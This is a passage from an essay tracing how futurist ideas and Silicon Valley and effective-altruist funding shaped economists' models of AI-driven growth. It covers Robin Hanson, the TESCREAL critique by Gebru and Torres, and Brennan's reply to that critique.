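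That October, Hanson also edited a discussion of Vinge's idea of the singularity for *Extropy*. The growth paper, though, looks like economics. Seven of its twelve references are to works by economists: Ricardo, Keynes, Leontief, Simon, Samuelson, Solow and Robert Barro, whose growth textbook Hanson used. Only two come from transhumanist publications, his own article in *Extropy* and one by Moravec in the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

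The paper never became a peer-reviewed article, and Hanson's vita lists it under "Futurism". By April 2022 it had 69 citations and his paper on growth modes had 93, out of 5,244 for all his work. Economists were much more willing to support his betting markets. In 2008 he published "The Promise of Prediction Markets" in *Science* with 21 co-authors, five of whom had won or would later win the Nobel prize in economics. That article had 525 citations.

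Journalists noticed Hanson's Extropian ties in 2003, after the Pentagon cancelled its Policy Analysis Market. The Register's *‘I Married an Extropian’* (2003) printed readers' letters about the group, including one from a university friend of one founder. The friend had visited both founders in the late 1980s, when they were graduate students at the University of Southern California, and wrote that if they had rich backers, "they certainly concealed it well". The Extropians therefore began among students in Los Angeles, though their ideas later spread in Silicon Valley.

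### Who paid Hanson

For most of his career, nobody paid Hanson to study AI's economic effects. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, supported him while he wrote the growth model. In a May 2015 proposal to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology, he wrote that no person or organisation had intentionally funded his work on emulations, which he could do because, as a tenured professor, he controlled most of his own time. The proposal is included in George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*. His advance for *The Age of Em* was $1,000.

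Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016) announced a grant of $277,435 over three years. Open Philanthropy added more money in July 2017. Good Ventures' *George Mason University — Research into Future AI Scenarios* (2016) records the same award. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, so by 2016 Silicon Valley money was funding Hanson's research. The university's budget, slightly smaller than the final grant, included about $106,000 for part of his salary and $93,000 for an assistant.

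This money arrived 22 years after the article on uploads and 18 years after the growth model, so it can't explain either. It may explain what he worked on afterwards. He warned in his proposal that without funding he would probably turn to other subjects, although grant applicants often write this.

Open Philanthropy funded Hanson despite his disagreement with the AI-risk community. Two months before the award, it had published a conversation with him, *Professor Robin Hanson, Associate Professor of Economics, George Mason University* (2016), about why he doubted a sudden takeoff. The grant paid him to study a future in which software improves steadily and many owners control it. He said he was well suited to this because economics "focuses mainly on positive analysis of multi-polar social scenarios", meaning that it predicts what happens when many independent parties interact. His training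 in economics may have biased him towards futures with many competing owners.

Hanson was also a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024. Bostrom directed the institute, which was started with a large donation from the technology writer James Martin. Hanson belonged to this network for decades, often as a dissenter. He spent most of his debate with Yudkowsky disagreeing with him, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, published it.

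The origin of his politics is harder to trace. Wescott reports that he leans libertarian, like much of George Mason's economics department. The Extropians were also libertarian, as was the Institute for Humane Studies, which gave him a fellowship in 1993 and later supported the people who wrote the interest-rate essay. Any of these could have influenced him, or he could have sought them out because he already agreed.

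### Thiel, Cowen, Oxford and the AI companies

The Silicon Valley investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal, argued that progress had stalled almost everywhere outside computing. Cowen dedicated *The Great Stagnation* to him and to the economist Michael Mandel. In 2018 Thiel's foundation gave $1 million to launch Emergent Ventures, Cowen's grant programme for unusual projects. Globaia, whose website summarises Gebru and Torres's critique, lists Thiel as a major funder of the rationalists, the community that formed around Yudkowsky.

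Thiel therefore supported both Cowen, who thought innovation had slowed, and people who feared an intelligence explosion. This makes him important to both debates, but it is weak evidence that Cowen's thesis came from Silicon Valley. The productivity slowdown appears in official statistics, and Gordon, working in Illinois, drew a gloomier conclusion from similar data. Thiel had even less influence on Brynjolfsson, who cited Thiel's views on entrepreneurship when telling Wescott why he thought economics needed more people like Hanson.

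Effective-altruist money has had a more direct effect on growth theory. Open Philanthropy was one of the main funders of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good with limited resources. The institute's working papers included Trammell and Korinek's survey of growth models and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of existential risk. Without this money, both papers might have appeared later or not at all. Aschenbrenner later worked at OpenAI and then started an investment fund that specialises in AI, so he now has a financial stake in the subject.

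AI and technology companies also hire economists directly. Hal Varian was a prominent Berkeley professor before he joined Google, and Korinek and Restrepo have taken roles at Anthropic. All three were already established economists, so they didn't learn their methods from the companies. But an economist who wants to keep a position at a company, or access to its data, has a reason to soften criticism of it.

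### The four checks applied

The table applies the checks on question, tools, venue and money to the main works.

| Work | Source of the question | Tools | Venue | Money and stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's growth model (1998) | AI research, the Extropians, and economists since Ricardo | Solow's growth model | Mailing list and his own website | A health charity; Open Philanthropy much later |
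| Nordhaus on the singularity | Good, Kurzweil, Moravec, Bostrom | Growth theory, Baumol, national accounts | Economics journal | Declared no financial conflict |
| Aghion, Jones and Jones | Zeira for automation; Good, Vinge and Kurzweil for the singularity | Zeira, Baumol, growth theory | NBER conference | Conference funders included a programme for start-ups |
| Bloom and colleagues on ideas | Jones's work of 1995 | Growth accounting | Economics journal | Sloan Foundation, European Research Council |
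| Jones on extinction risk | The public debate about AI risk | Utility theory, the value of a life | Economics journal | Stanford professorship |
| Feedback models of 2026 | Good's explosion and the debate over AI timelines | Growth theory | Working papers | Some authors work at AI-safety groups; one later joined Anthropic |

Only Bloom and colleagues pass all four checks easily, and theirs is the only one of these works that isn't about AI. But one of Bloom's co-authors, Michael Webb, also worked with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, on a study of patents that Aghion and colleagues cite.

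The equations in every row come from economics, but some of the numbers come from outside it. Hanson's tenfold jump in growth depends on the trend in computer prices, and Cunningham and colleagues measure AI progress with Epoch AI's index. An economist's answer can therefore depend mainly on a technologist's forecast, even if the growth theory is sound.

Aghion and colleagues open with two definitions of AI. One, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. This definition treats intelligence as one general ability, but the paper's equations don't use it because they describe which tasks machines do.

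The question is also older than the culture of Silicon Valley. Nordhaus notes that people often credit the idea of a singularity to the mathematician John von Neumann. The only evidence for this is a 1958 tribute by Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Von Neumann worked at Princeton and Good in England. Vinge, Kurzweil and Extropians such as Yudkowsky popularised the idea, and Yudkowsky built an institute around it.

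### The TESCREAL critique at its strongest

Gebru and Torres published their paper on TESCREAL in the online journal *First Monday* in April 2024. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they wanted to know how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI. They argue that the values behind much of this pursuit are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards. According to Globaia, their evidence also includes messages sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, in which leading members ranked races by intelligence. Hanson posted his model to that list in 1998, but this is not evidence of his own views on race.

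The critique doesn't require a conspiracy, and Globaia notes that many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies. Torres argues in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that people who expect AI to bring utopia and people who expect it to bring extinction share the same origins. If that is right, a debate between the two sides can look open even though almost nobody in it questions whether anyone should build such machines.

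Applied to economists, the argument would be that a small group of futurists decided that AI research leads to machines that surpass people at everything, and rich technologists paid for institutes to study the consequences. On this view, economists then accepted the machines as a premise and asked only how fast growth would be. In Hanson's equation L = H + U, people and machines are interchangeable amounts of the same thing, much like a eugenicist's single scale of ability. The resulting growth rates have the authority of economics, and companies can use them to make their product seem inevitable and worth almost any investment, while fewer economists study the harm that AI does to people now.

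Some evidence supports these ties. Korinek and Suh's dates for AGI, the rapid scenario in the survey of economists, and the question behind Davidson's study of explosive growth all came from outside economics. Silicon Valley money funded the survey and Davidson's study.

The comparison with eugenics is the weakest part of the argument. In 1821 Ricardo discussed machines that replace labourers, and Samuelson's robot did exactly the work of one man. Growth economists treat workers as interchangeable to keep the mathematics simple, and they did so before the Extropians existed. Newer models usually include many tasks, with people better at some and machines better at others, so they don't need a single scale of intelligence.

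Gebru and Torres mainly criticise the people and organisations that promote or build AGI. Globaia's summary lists eighteen people, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Kurzweil, Thiel and Elon Musk, but no economists. Even Hanson is missing, though he fits the description better than several people on the list. He wrote for the Extropians' magazine, worked with Bostrom's institute and expects emulated minds to replace humans at work.

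### Replies to the critique

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that the term "TESCREAL" is useful for pointing out assumptions that people in Silicon Valley no longer notice. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cost lives. Both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about nearly everything but both believe in elections and free speech.

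Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Economists are a good test of this. Contact with futurists influenced what Caplan and Nordhaus wrote about much more than what they concluded. Caplan has lunch with Hanson a few times a week, yet he dismissed the main growth forecast in *The Age of Em*. Nordhaus took his question from Good and Kurzweil but concluded that the singularity is not near.

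Personal ties are even weaker evidence. In 2019 Hanson, Torres and others published a paper in the journal *Foresight* on the long-term future of civilisation. Brennan notes that Torres was a longtermist before deciding that the ideology was harmful. Judging people by their co-authors and old affiliations would put Torres in the bundle as well.

Brennan also argues that Torres and the longtermists mainly disagree about facts. People who think AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy. Brennan slightly overstates this, because people who care equally about all future generations will also accept larger sacrifices to avoid a small risk, as Jones's models show. But Brennan is right about disagreements over the timing of AI and its effect on growth, which are factual.

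The origin of an idea doesn't determine whether it is true. If machines could do all human work, output would depend on how many machines people built, no matter who first imagined them. But origin does affect how strongly agreement between economists and technologists supports a claim. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and each group is twice as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. If the two groups examine it separately and both endorse it, its probability rises to 80%. If the economists copied the technologists, it rises only to 67%. Korinek and Suh used Hinton's guess about when AGI will arrive in a growth model, which doesn't make the guess more reliable, but their calculation of how fast a fully automated economy would grow doesn't depend on it.
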